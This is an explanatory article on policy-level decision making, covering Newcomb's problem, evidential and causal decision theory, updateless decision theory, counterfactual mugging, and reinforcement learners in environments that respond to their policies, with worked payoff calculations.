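# Policy-level decision making: how an agent's known decision procedure affects outcomes apart from its actions

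## Actions, policies and Newcomb's problem

Policy-level decision making is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. It arises whenever people, institutions or programs treat an agent according to how they expect it to decide. For example, a woman asks a colleague for $500 until payday, with no paperwork and no practical way for him to enforce the debt. He lends or declines based on whether he expects her to repay once she has the money and nothing compels her to. If he declines, she goes without the loan because of how he thinks she makes decisions, before she has had any chance to repay or default.

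An *action* is what an agent does on one occasion, given what it knows at the time. Repaying $500 this Friday is an action. A *policy* is a complete rule that fixes what the agent would do for each thing it might observe, such as "repay if my salary has arrived, ask for another week if it has not". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes policies as mappings from observations to actions. Two possible observations and two available actions give four policies, and n observations and k actions give k to the power n. A *decision procedure* is the process, in a brain or a program, that turns observations into actions. Different procedures can carry out the same policy. For example, one borrower may repay because she has worked out what her reputation is worth, and another out of a habit her parents taught her. A *predictor* is anyone or anything that acts on a forecast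 of the agent's choice, so the colleague deciding whether to lend the $500 is a predictor, though probably not a very accurate one.

Most decisions do not require these distinctions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can just compare the two actions, because the weather does not depend on what kind of person she is. Difficulties arise when the outcome depends on a prediction based on what kind of person she is. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

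### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, and that "Newcombmania" among philosophers followed his 1969 essay on it.

A person faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, which is *one-boxing*, or take both, which is *two-boxing*, and she keeps whatever she finds. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied her and forecast her choice. If the forecast was one-boxing, the predictor put the million in the opaque box; if it was two-boxing, the predictor left that box empty. She knows all of this except the forecast itself. (Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's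 version, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out, but the clear box is easier to picture and leaves the structure alone.)

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists some conditions that usually go unstated: the person cares only about the money, plays once, knows nothing about herself that should make her think the predictor is better or worse at forecasting her than at forecasting others, and has ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes. The last condition is important because thinking she did earlier might have influenced the forecast in the ordinary causal way, and the two theories that the puzzle sets against each other could then agree.

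### What the two theories recommend

Both theories start from expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. For an action a and possible states of the world s, the formula is

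EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

where U(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s, and P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent does a.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action whose causal effects it expects to be best. Of the several formulations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis's is the shortest:

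EU(a) = Σ P(k) × U(a, k)

Here each k is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not causally depend on what it does now. Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses: that the million is there whatever the agent does, and that it is absent whatever the agent does. The probability term no longer includes the action, and this is the only source of the disagreement.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, illustrates the contrast with smoking. The evidential quantity, E(U | A = a), compares people who in fact smoke with people who do not. The causal quantity, E(U(a)), compares a world in which an outside intervention made everybody smoke with one in which it made everybody abstain. If a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes, the two comparisons can give very different results.

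Now for the sums. Let the predictor be right with probability p, whichever choice the person makes, and let dollars stand for utility. Under EDT:

- One-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000.
- Two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000, which simplifies to (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, that is $990,000 against $11,000, and an agent following EDT takes one box.

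For CDT, let q be the person's probability that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice cannot alter the contents, so q is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, and neither value depends on p, so an agent following CDT takes both boxes however good the predictor is.

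How good must the predictor be before the theories conflict? EDT favours one-boxing when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Collecting the terms in p gives 2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000, so p must exceed 0.5005. That is barely better than a coin toss.

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing under EDT | Two-boxing under EDT | Two-boxing's lead under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
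| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.60 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.90 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

The figure of 0.5005 depends on the size of the prizes. With a possible prize of M and a sure sum of K, the break-even accuracy is 1/2 + K/(2M). The predictor has to be right more than 55% of the time if the prize is ten times the sure sum, as in some tellings, and more than 75% of the time if it is only twice the sure sum.

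"Accuracy" also has to be defined carefully, a difficulty that Neal traces to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. The predictor is right 99% of the time, yet no one-boxer ever finds the million. Neal therefore requires the same accuracy among people who take one box as among people who take two. If the two rates differ, the algebra above shows that EDT favours one-boxing when they add up to more than 1.001. In this example the rates are 0 for one-boxers and 1 for two-boxers, which add up to 1, so EDT favours two-boxing.

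### The argument for each choice

The case for two-boxing is an argument from *dominance*. One option dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world, so there is no need to know which state is the actual one. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is in the opaque box, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a variant in which the person has a friend who helped the predictor and knows what is inside. The friend, wishing her well, would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one was full or empty. The person therefore already knows what a fully informed well-wisher would tell her, and it seems perverse to do something else because she knows less.

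The case for one-boxing rests on expected payoff. When the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. The person choosing has no reason to think she is an exception, so her best estimate of what she will get from either choice is the average for people who make it. Since money is her only goal by stipulation, on this argument she should take one box.

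One-boxers can point out that dominance reasoning sometimes fails badly. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in either case she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as unrelated to studying. One-boxers accuse two-boxers of the same mistake, since the opaque box is very probably full for someone who takes one box and very probably empty for someone who takes two. Schmidtz and Wright show that whether dominance reasoning applies depends on how the table is drawn up. If the columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither option dominates.

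Two-boxers answer that studying *causes* passing, whereas nothing the person does now can put money into a box. Nozick illustrates this in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column made up largely of Nozick's comments on readers' letters. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom carried a gene that causes both early death and a scholarly temperament. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career cannot change who his father was.

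The parallel between the gene case and Newcomb's problem is good, but it does not settle the argument. Nozick himself warned that a clear case cannot settle a hard one until somebody explains why the hard one is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares say the cases differ because a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a gene does not. The dispute is mostly about whether that difference should matter.

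Counting opinions has not settled the question either. Of the first 148 letters to the magazine, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest said the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and five people proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers surveyed in 2020 leaned the other way, with 39.0% favouring both boxes and 31.2% favouring one.

### Omega

Nozick called his predictor a "Being" and suggested it might be a graduate student from another planet testing a theory of human psychology. Academic writers usually say "the predictor". People discussing decision theory online usually call it *Omega*, meaning an imagined honest predictor that is almost never wrong. Contributors to the discussion forum LessWrong have added that Omega has made no known errors in hundreds of trials, has never lied about the rules, deals with each person only once, and uses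 neither time travel nor mind control.

Each of these stipulations removes a complication from the example. If Omega might be lying, the person could sensibly take both boxes out of suspicion. If it came back every year, she might take one box to build a reputation, which would be consistent with CDT. If time travel were possible, her choice could cause the million to be there. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* adds that the clear box burns up if she leaves it behind, so that she need not wonder who else might get the $1,000.

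EDT and CDT already conflict over a predictor that is right 51% of the time, as the break-even figure shows. Omega's near-perfect accuracy makes the problem more compelling. Nozick supposed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were 0.6, but Neal doubts this and thinks many people would still take one. High accuracy also makes it harder for people to see themselves as exceptions. Someone facing a predictor that is right nine times in ten may suspect that she belongs to the other tenth, but that thought is much less tempting if the predictor errs once in ten thousand. Complete infallibility would make it unclear what would be true in the case where someone takes both boxes and finds the million, a problem avoided by making the predictor almost never wrong.

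The essay *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* concludes that any situation in which another agent knows something about how one decides, however imperfectly, has the structure of Newcomb's problem. This is slightly too broad as a condition for conflict between EDT and CDT, which requires the predictor to beat chance by a margin that depends on the stakes. If the prize is only twice the sure sum, for example, 70% accuracy is not enough. But the predictor need not be an alien, and might reach the required accuracy by consulting a record, reading a face or running a simulation.

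### Action or policy

In Newcomb's problem the person observes nothing informative before she chooses, so she has only two policies, one for each action. Even so, evaluating the policies can favor a different choice from evaluating the actions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows why, using a diagram with one node for the decision and another for the rule that produces it. The forecast depends on the rule. If only the decision changes, the forecast stays the same and two-boxing yields $1,000 more, but changing the rule also changes the forecast, so at 99% accuracy one-boxing yields $979,000 more on average.

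*Policy-level evaluation* means ranking policies by the results expected from having them, including how others respond to them, and then acting on the best one. In Newcomb's problem it favours one-boxing, by the same calculation as EDT, though the two methods can recommend different actions when the agent observes something before acting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, causal decision theorists can agree that a person expecting to meet such a predictor would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational at the time of the choice. They also accept that one-boxers generally end up richer, but dispute that this shows one-boxing to be rational. The case of the colleague with $500 to lend raises the same question as Newcomb's problem, which is whether an agent, when others respond to how it decides, should evaluate its individual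 action or the policy that action belongs to.

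## Choosing a policy before the facts are known

Newcomb's problem offers only two policies to compare, but most real choices come after some observation. The borrower, for example, knows by Friday whether her salary has arrived. Policy-level evaluation then takes four steps:

1. List every mapping from possible observations to available actions.
2. Work out the expected utility of having each mapping, using the *prior*, which is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before making the observations in question.
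3. Pick the mapping with the highest expected utility.
4. Make the observation, look up the action that the chosen mapping gives for it, and take that action.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the view that an agent should choose the policy that looks best from the prior, and follow it whatever it then observes. Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed the theory there in 2009 and revised it the next year. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), states the revised version as a formula:

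EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f maps observations to actions. Dai treats the world as a computer program, or as a list of programs if the agent is unsure which world it lives in, and E is one complete account of how those programs might run. U(E) is the value the agent assigns to E. M(f, E) is the probability that events would go as E describes if the agent implemented f, and the sum runs over every possible E. Dai calls M "mathematical intuition", and neither Dai nor McAllister explains how to compute it. Theories differ over how M should connect a choice with a prediction of that choice, but the examples below need only a predictor that forecasts the agent's policy with a stated accuracy.

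The agent finds the best mapping, f*, before it reads its input X, and then returns f*(X). Because the formula contains no observation, the agent can do the whole calculation once, in advance, and consult the result afterwards.

The drawback is that the number of mappings grows quickly. Two actions and ten possible observations give 1,024 mappings, and the number grows much faster when signals arrive one after another. Suppose an agent receives one yes-or-no signal a day for ten days and makes a yes-or-no choice after each. It could face any of 2,046 different histories, so it has 2 to the power 2,046 possible policies, a number with 616 digits. The four steps define which policy is best, but nobody could carry them out literally on a problem of that size.

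### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The small one holds $1,000, and the person can see whether the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing before she decides what to take.

Omega's rule now needs rewording, because Omega cannot always follow "fill the large box if she will take only that box". She might intend to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. Whatever Omega then does, its forecast will be wrong. The usual version avoids this by having Omega fill the large box if and only if it predicts that she would take only that box *on seeing it full*. The rule could equally well depend on what she would do on seeing it empty.

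She has two possible observations and two actions, so there are four policies. The table gives the expected payoff of each, for an Omega that never errs and for one that is right 99% of the time.

| If full, take | If empty, take | Omega asks about full, never errs | Omega asks about full, 99% right | Omega asks about empty, never errs | Omega asks about empty, 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
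| One | One | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One | Both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Both | One | $0 | $10,010 | $1,001,000 | $990,990 |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

When Omega predicts what a person would do on seeing the large box full, and never errs, two policies tie at $1,000,000: always taking one box, and taking one box if the large one is full but both if it is empty. They tie because a person with either policy never sees the large box empty. If Omega errs one time in a hundred, the second policy is best, because the person can still take the $1,000 when an error leaves the large box empty. Its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. This policy beats always taking both boxes as long as Omega is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

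If Omega predicts what the agent would do on finding the large box empty, the best policy is the reverse: take both boxes when the large one is full, and leave the $1,000 when it is empty. An agent with this policy nearly always finds the million and takes the $1,000 as well, but gets nothing in the rare cases when Omega errs.

This is a case where evidential decision theory (EDT) and policy-level evaluation part company. Once she can see the million, taking one box is no longer good news about anything, and taking both pays $1,000 more. EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) therefore both recommend taking both boxes, whether the large one is full or empty. That is the bottom row of the table, worth $11,000 with a 99% accurate Omega. (The errors matter here for a technical reason too. If Omega never erred, a person who takes both boxes could not be looking at a full one, and EDT would have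 to condition on an event of probability zero.)

### Counterfactual mugging

In the transparent-box problem, a person who leaves the $1,000 behind at least gets $1 million. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) introduced a case where the person who pays gets nothing. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega, whom she knows to be honest, explains this arrangement and tells her that the coin landed tails.

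Only the request for money calls for a decision, so there are two policies. From the standpoint of someone who does not yet know how the coin fell, they are worth

- pay when asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = +$4,950
- refuse when asked: $0

Once she knows the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The only difference from the first calculation is that the probability of heads is now zero instead of a half.

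Nesov's scenario rules out the easy reasons to pay. The deal happens only once, so she gains nothing from a reputation for paying. She did not know about it before the toss, so she could not have made a *commitment*, a step taken in advance that makes a later action certain or penalizes departing from it. (Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses.) She also cannot appeal to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and say that another version of her might be collecting the $10,000, because the coin gives the same result in practically every branch. People disagree about whether it is rational to pay at this point, but both calculations are correct.

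*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) rewrites the problem as an eight-line program. Dai swaps the sides of the coin, but this description keeps Nesov's. The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program runs the agent's decision procedure and subtracts $100 if the output is "pay". On heads, it runs a routine that predicts what the procedure would have output on tails, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". The agent wants the highest average balance over the two runs. Paying leaves it with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, which is $4,950 less on average, the same difference as in Nesov's version.

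In the program, paying does better on average than refusing if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time about both payers and refusers. Paying costs $50 on average, since the request comes half the time. It earns an average of $5,000 (half of $10,000) times the increase in the chance of a "pay" prediction, so it needs to raise that chance by just over one percentage point.

### When updating gives the same answer

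It may seem reckless to choose without updating on what one has observed. Dai's second example shows that the method often reproduces ordinary updating anyway. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The agent looks for the mapping from past draws to predictions with the best average score over every order in which the balls could come out. That mapping always answers with the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left: 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on. These are exactly the probabilities an agent would reach by updating after each draw. (They give the same total score, about −7.98, for each of the 252 possible colour sequences.)

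The reason is simple algebra. Suppose the chance of making an observation o does not depend on the agent's policy, and what happens after o depends only on the action taken there. Write P(o) for the chance of the observation and V(o, a) for the expected utility of doing a after it. Then

EU(f) = Σ P(o) × V(o, f(o))

Each term contains only one of the policy's actions, so the agent can maximise the terms separately. P(o) multiplies every option in its term equally, so it doesn't affect which is best. Choosing the best policy in advance therefore leads to the same actions as choosing the best action after updating.

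Finding the best response to each combination of signals separately takes far less work than comparing whole policies. Poole (2001) illustrates this with decision networks, which are diagrams showing what each choice and outcome depends on, in an example about whether to call the fire department. With five yes-or-no signals, the decision-maker solves 32 small problems instead of comparing about 4.3 billion policies.

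A predictor can make choosing a whole policy give different results from choosing the best action after each observation, in two ways. First, the probability of an observation, P(o), can depend on the policy. In the transparent-box problem, for example, the policy affects the chance of seeing a full box. Second, the value of acting after one observation, V, can depend on what the agent would do after a different one. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair whatever the agent's policy is, but the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. If neither happens, and nobody has predicted the action itself as in the original Newcomb's problem, the agent can ignore policies and do what seems best at the time.

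### Two numbered copies

Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0, did not rank whole mappings. On receiving an input X it considered each possible output Y and calculated

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent were to return Y on input X. The sum still covers every way the world might have gone, including those that X rules out, so UDT 1.0 pays in counterfactual mugging. Dai had assumed that choosing each output in this way would add up to the best overall policy. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the first version to 13 August 2009 and the correction, UDT 1.1, to 18 February 2010.

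A small coordination problem prompted the correction. Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied, that the copies are numbered 1 and 2, and that it is number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

UDT 1.0 has trouble because the copies run the same code and the numbers carry no useful information. Any reason for copy 1 to output A is equally a reason for copy 2 to output A. Copy 1 may well conclude that if it chooses A, so will its twin, and that the same goes for B. Both options then look worthless, and the copies probably do end up choosing the same letter. UDT 1.1 has each copy evaluate the four functions from numbers to letters:

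| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The two middle functions tie. Since both copies do the same calculation before either looks at its number, any fixed tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, leads them to the same function. With alphabetical order, copy 1 then looks up "1" and outputs A, and copy 2 looks up "2" and outputs B. If each copy instead broke the tie with its own coin toss, they would pick different functions half the time and output the same letter.

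UDT 1.0 can have this problem even when there are no ties. Suppose an agent sees a coin land and must then ask for $10 or $20, and it receives the money only if it would have made the same request had the coin landed the other way. If it expects that it would have asked for $10 on tails, then asking for $10 is best on heads. The same reasoning applies on tails, so the agent can get stuck with $10. An agent that compares whole policies finds that always asking for $10 yields $10, always asking for $20 yields $20, and the two mixed policies yield nothing, so it asks for $20.

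Garrabrant nevertheless prefers UDT 1.0 in *Functional Side Effects*, objecting that UDT 1.1 has a copy that has already received the number 1 reason as though it also had complete control of what the other copy does with the number 2, when it can choose only its own output. Garrabrant accepts that this is harmless in Dai's problem, where the copies want the same thing, but not in general. If copy 1 would be terminated when the letters match and copy 2 when they differ, Garrabrant would choose at random so that the other copy could not exploit a predictable choice.

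The modified problem is hard for policy-level evaluation. Exactly one copy dies under each of the four functions, so an agent that has not yet seen its number, and thinks both numbers equally likely, has no reason to prefer one function over another. Suppose the tie-breaking rule selects the function that assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. The letters differ, so copy 2 dies, although it could have saved itself by choosing A. Copy 2's only reason to follow the function is that it looked as good as any other before copy 2 knew its number.

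McAllister replied in the comments on Garrabrant's post that the agent puts the input aside unread, chooses the function, and then reads the input, so it does not have to pretend it has forgotten anything. On this view, whether one copy thereby "controls" the other is just a matter of wording. If reading the number would change what the agent wants, it has even more reason to choose beforehand, because its future self may work against its present preferences. This is a good answer for a program built to work in that order, but it is less helpful to a person who already knows her number when she first hears about the problem, as in Dai's story.

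### Which prior?

An agent that does not update relies entirely on its prior beliefs about the world, and in some problems the recommended action depends on that prior. In counterfactual mugging, let h be the prior probability of heads. Paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, which is positive only if h is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. Even under UDT, an agent that was nearly certain from the outset that the coin would land tails should refuse to pay.

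Readers of Nesov's post found a more awkward case. One of them imagined "No-mega", a being just as honest as Omega that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* to pay Omega. Suppose a person will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (The commenter who worked this out used a prize of ten times the payment, where Nesov's is a hundred times, and got 9/29, or about 0.31.)

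The natural reply, that No-mega is irrelevant because she has met Omega, relies on updating on an observation, which UDT says not to do. As another commenter objected, if she keeps only the beliefs she had before any of this happened, every predictor she might have met counts, including No-mega. If she uses everything she knows now, the coin has landed tails and paying just loses $100. Nesov's figure of $4,950 applies at a point in between, when she knows Omega's rules but not the result of the toss.

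Defenders of UDT can say that Omega's offer deserves far more prior weight than the same offer with No-mega secretly watching, because the second story adds details to the first, and added details can only make a story less probable. That seems right as far as it goes, but the agent must still judge how probable various predictors are, and the instruction "do not update" does not supply that judgement. The instruction also does not specify where the prior ends and the observations begin. In the exchange with Garrabrant, McAllister agreed that the "input" is whatever the agent has not yet processed, and that everything else it knows belongs to its decision procedure and may affect its probabilities. If so, an agent that has already processed the word "tails" might reasonably count it as part of the prior and refuse to pay.

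An agent that never updates also has a harder time recovering from a bad prior. Suppose an agent's prior gives some weight to a world that rewards one particular policy and severely punishes any departure from it, however late. If the agent updated, it would give this world less weight as evidence came in against it. Without updating, it may follow the policy forever because of a world it has every reason to think isn't the actual one.

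### Who gets the benefit

The transparent-box problem and counterfactual mugging both ask an agent to give up money for the sake of a policy, but they differ in who benefits. The person who leaves $1,000 beside a full box is the one who has just received $1,000,000, and she almost certainly would not have received it with a different policy. The borrower who repays her colleague has likewise already had the use of the $500. Both can see what they gained. Anyone doubtful could watch a hundred people with each policy face the problem and see which group ended up richer.

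Someone who pays Omega after the coin lands tails loses $100 and gets nothing in return. She would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it did not. Paying is advantageous only from the standpoint of the prior, so someone who rejects the prior has no remaining reason to pay. A decision theory can consistently recommend the policy-level choice when the payer herself gains without recommending it when only a counterfactual self does. Counterfactual mugging is therefore a more demanding test of UDT than cases where the payer gains.

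One reader of Nesov's post proposed an everyday equivalent. A company is selling the last two of a hundred $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and nobody has won yet. It calls at a man's house while he is out, and his neighbour Bob buys a ticket for him. The ticket loses, and Bob asks the man for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay, and that seems fair, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it.

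Other readers pointed out two differences. The man has to go on living next to Bob and would like more such favours, which gives him an ordinary causal reason to pay. The story also gives no indication that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected not to be repaid, whereas Omega awards the prize only if it expects the person to pay. Without these differences, the example would be much closer to Nesov's, and the intuition that one should pay would probably be weaker.

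### Do learning systems find the best policy?

So far the agent has known how others respond to each of its policies. A *reinforcement learning* system, a program that improves by trial and error using rewards, usually has to learn this. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as on its actions. In its practical example, a self-driving car that drives cautiously on randomly chosen days may have fewer accidents and lose little time, but once other drivers know that this type of car is always cautious, they start cutting it off.

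A *value-based* learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available given that the agent has that policy.

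Their version of Newcomb's problem shows why this can be a poor outcome. Let x be the probability with which the agent takes one box, and let the predictor expect one-boxing with the same probability. One-boxing earns 10x on average and two-boxing earns 10x + 5. Whatever x is, the learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more, so it two-boxes more and more often. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

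x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

which is highest when x = 1. The learner drives x down to 0 and ends up with 5 when it could have had 10. It does what CDT recommends, and it gets there without holding any view about causation, just by comparing what its actions earn. An agent that stops exploring can escape this result. If it gives up testing two-boxing early enough, it may settle on one-boxing, though only because it has stopped checking the alternative.

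Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in and goes there to meet him. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A common type of learner nearly always takes the action with the higher estimated value, so it cannot keep the probabilities equal and never converges. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which learners that randomise more smoothly almost surely fail to converge, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

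A similar distinction appears in *performative* reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment. The usual method, repeated retraining, measures the environment under the current policy, finds the best policy for that environment, deploys it, and starts again. If the policy stops changing, it is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is optimal in the environment it brings about. Always two-boxing is stable because it is the best response to boxes filled for a two-boxer. A *performatively optimal* policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it, which is the standard that policy-level evaluation uses. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that the stable policy can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount that further retraining does not remove.

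Chen and Huang's own algorithm searches directly for the optimal policy. It compares slightly different policies, each in the environment that it produces, and moves in the direction that does better. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, this comparison would show the average reward rising with x, which is not visible when comparing individual actions. Chen and Huang proved that the algorithm reaches the optimum in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation if the environment responds smoothly to changes in policy, the agent visits every state often enough, and the score includes a bonus for random behaviour that is large relative to the environment's sensitivity. The bonus is a drawback, because the optimum is then the best policy for a score that partly rewards randomness.

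Smoothness is a strong assumption when the environment contains other agents, who may switch abruptly from one response to another. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption and lets the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Mandal proved that a learner can always reach a weak kind of stability, in which no small adjustment to its policies looks worthwhile, but not always the stronger kind, in which no other policy looks better. In one example the weak condition holds exactly, yet every possible mixture misses the strong one by a definite margin. Even the stronger condition evaluates each alternative in the environments that the learner's current policies create, not in the one that the alternative would create, so a learner could meet it and still two-box.

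The remaining approach builds policy-level evaluation into the agent. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* with *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework for agents that cannot assign probabilities to all their hypotheses. Such an agent scores each policy by its expected value under the least favourable hypothesis and picks the one with the highest score. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of their value so that its later ranking of policies stays consistent with its earlier one.

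In their Newcomb test the clear box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's policy, with an accuracy that the experimenters varied from 0.5 to 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the accuracy is α, the average reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p increases this whenever 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, or α is above 0.55. This is also the break-even accuracy in the original problem when the prize is ten times the sure sum. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent correctly one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it. However, it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It used this information to carry out the four steps of policy selection, whereas Bell and colleagues' learners had to work from rewards alone.

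## How a predictor learns what an agent would do

The colleague with $500 to lend could predict whether the borrower will repay in more than one way. He might know only that she is a salaried accountant in her forties, and that most such people repay. Or he might know her well enough to predict how she will reason on Friday, when the money is in her account and nothing compels her to repay. If he relies on her job and age, he will lend to her even if she is someone who would keep the money, whereas if he follows her reasoning, he will lend only if it leads her to repay. The two methods could be equally accurate across all the people he lends to, but being someone who repays helps her get the loan only if he uses the second.

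### Predicting from traits

Neal describes a Newcomb problem that a wealthy and unscrupulous person could run today. People visit a facility where the predictor measures them, perhaps scans their brains, and investigates their histories before it fills the boxes.

The predictor sorts people into categories using yes-or-no attributes. Four attributes, such as whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume over 1,300 cubic centimetres, give 16 categories. None of these attributes has to cause anyone's choice. Height, for instance, correlates with sex, which may correlate with a preference for one box or two. The method works as long as one-boxing is more common in some categories than in others, as most habits are.

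To find out how common each choice is, the predictor has to deceive people, because their answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money. It runs trial sessions in which it claims an accuracy it does not yet have, say 70%, and bribes a few people to vouch for it. It then counts the choices and calculates the accuracy it could achieve. If the result is not 70%, it tries another claim on new people, since the claim may itself affect how they choose. Once the claimed accuracy matches the achievable accuracy, the predictor can make the claim truthfully.

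In one of Neal's worked examples, 80% of people belong to group A, where 5% take one box, and 20% belong to group B, where 55% do. If the predictor simply forecasts each group's more common choice, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group B and for a random 13.9% of group A, which makes it right 77% of the time. The average winnings then follow:

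| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who take one box | 5% | 55% | 15% |
| Chance that the opaque box is full | 13.9% | 100% | 31% |
| Average for one-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | about $770,000 |
| Average for two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | about $231,000 |

Other made-up populations give an accuracy of 71% with three groups, and 94% when all the one-boxers belong to a single small group. These figures show only what is arithmetically possible, as nobody has built the predictor. The nearest thing to data comes from an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their answers in earlier games, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted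 about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They had chosen the rule to fit the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on new ones. At the usual stakes, it could do much worse and still exceed the 50.05% accuracy above which evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend different choices.

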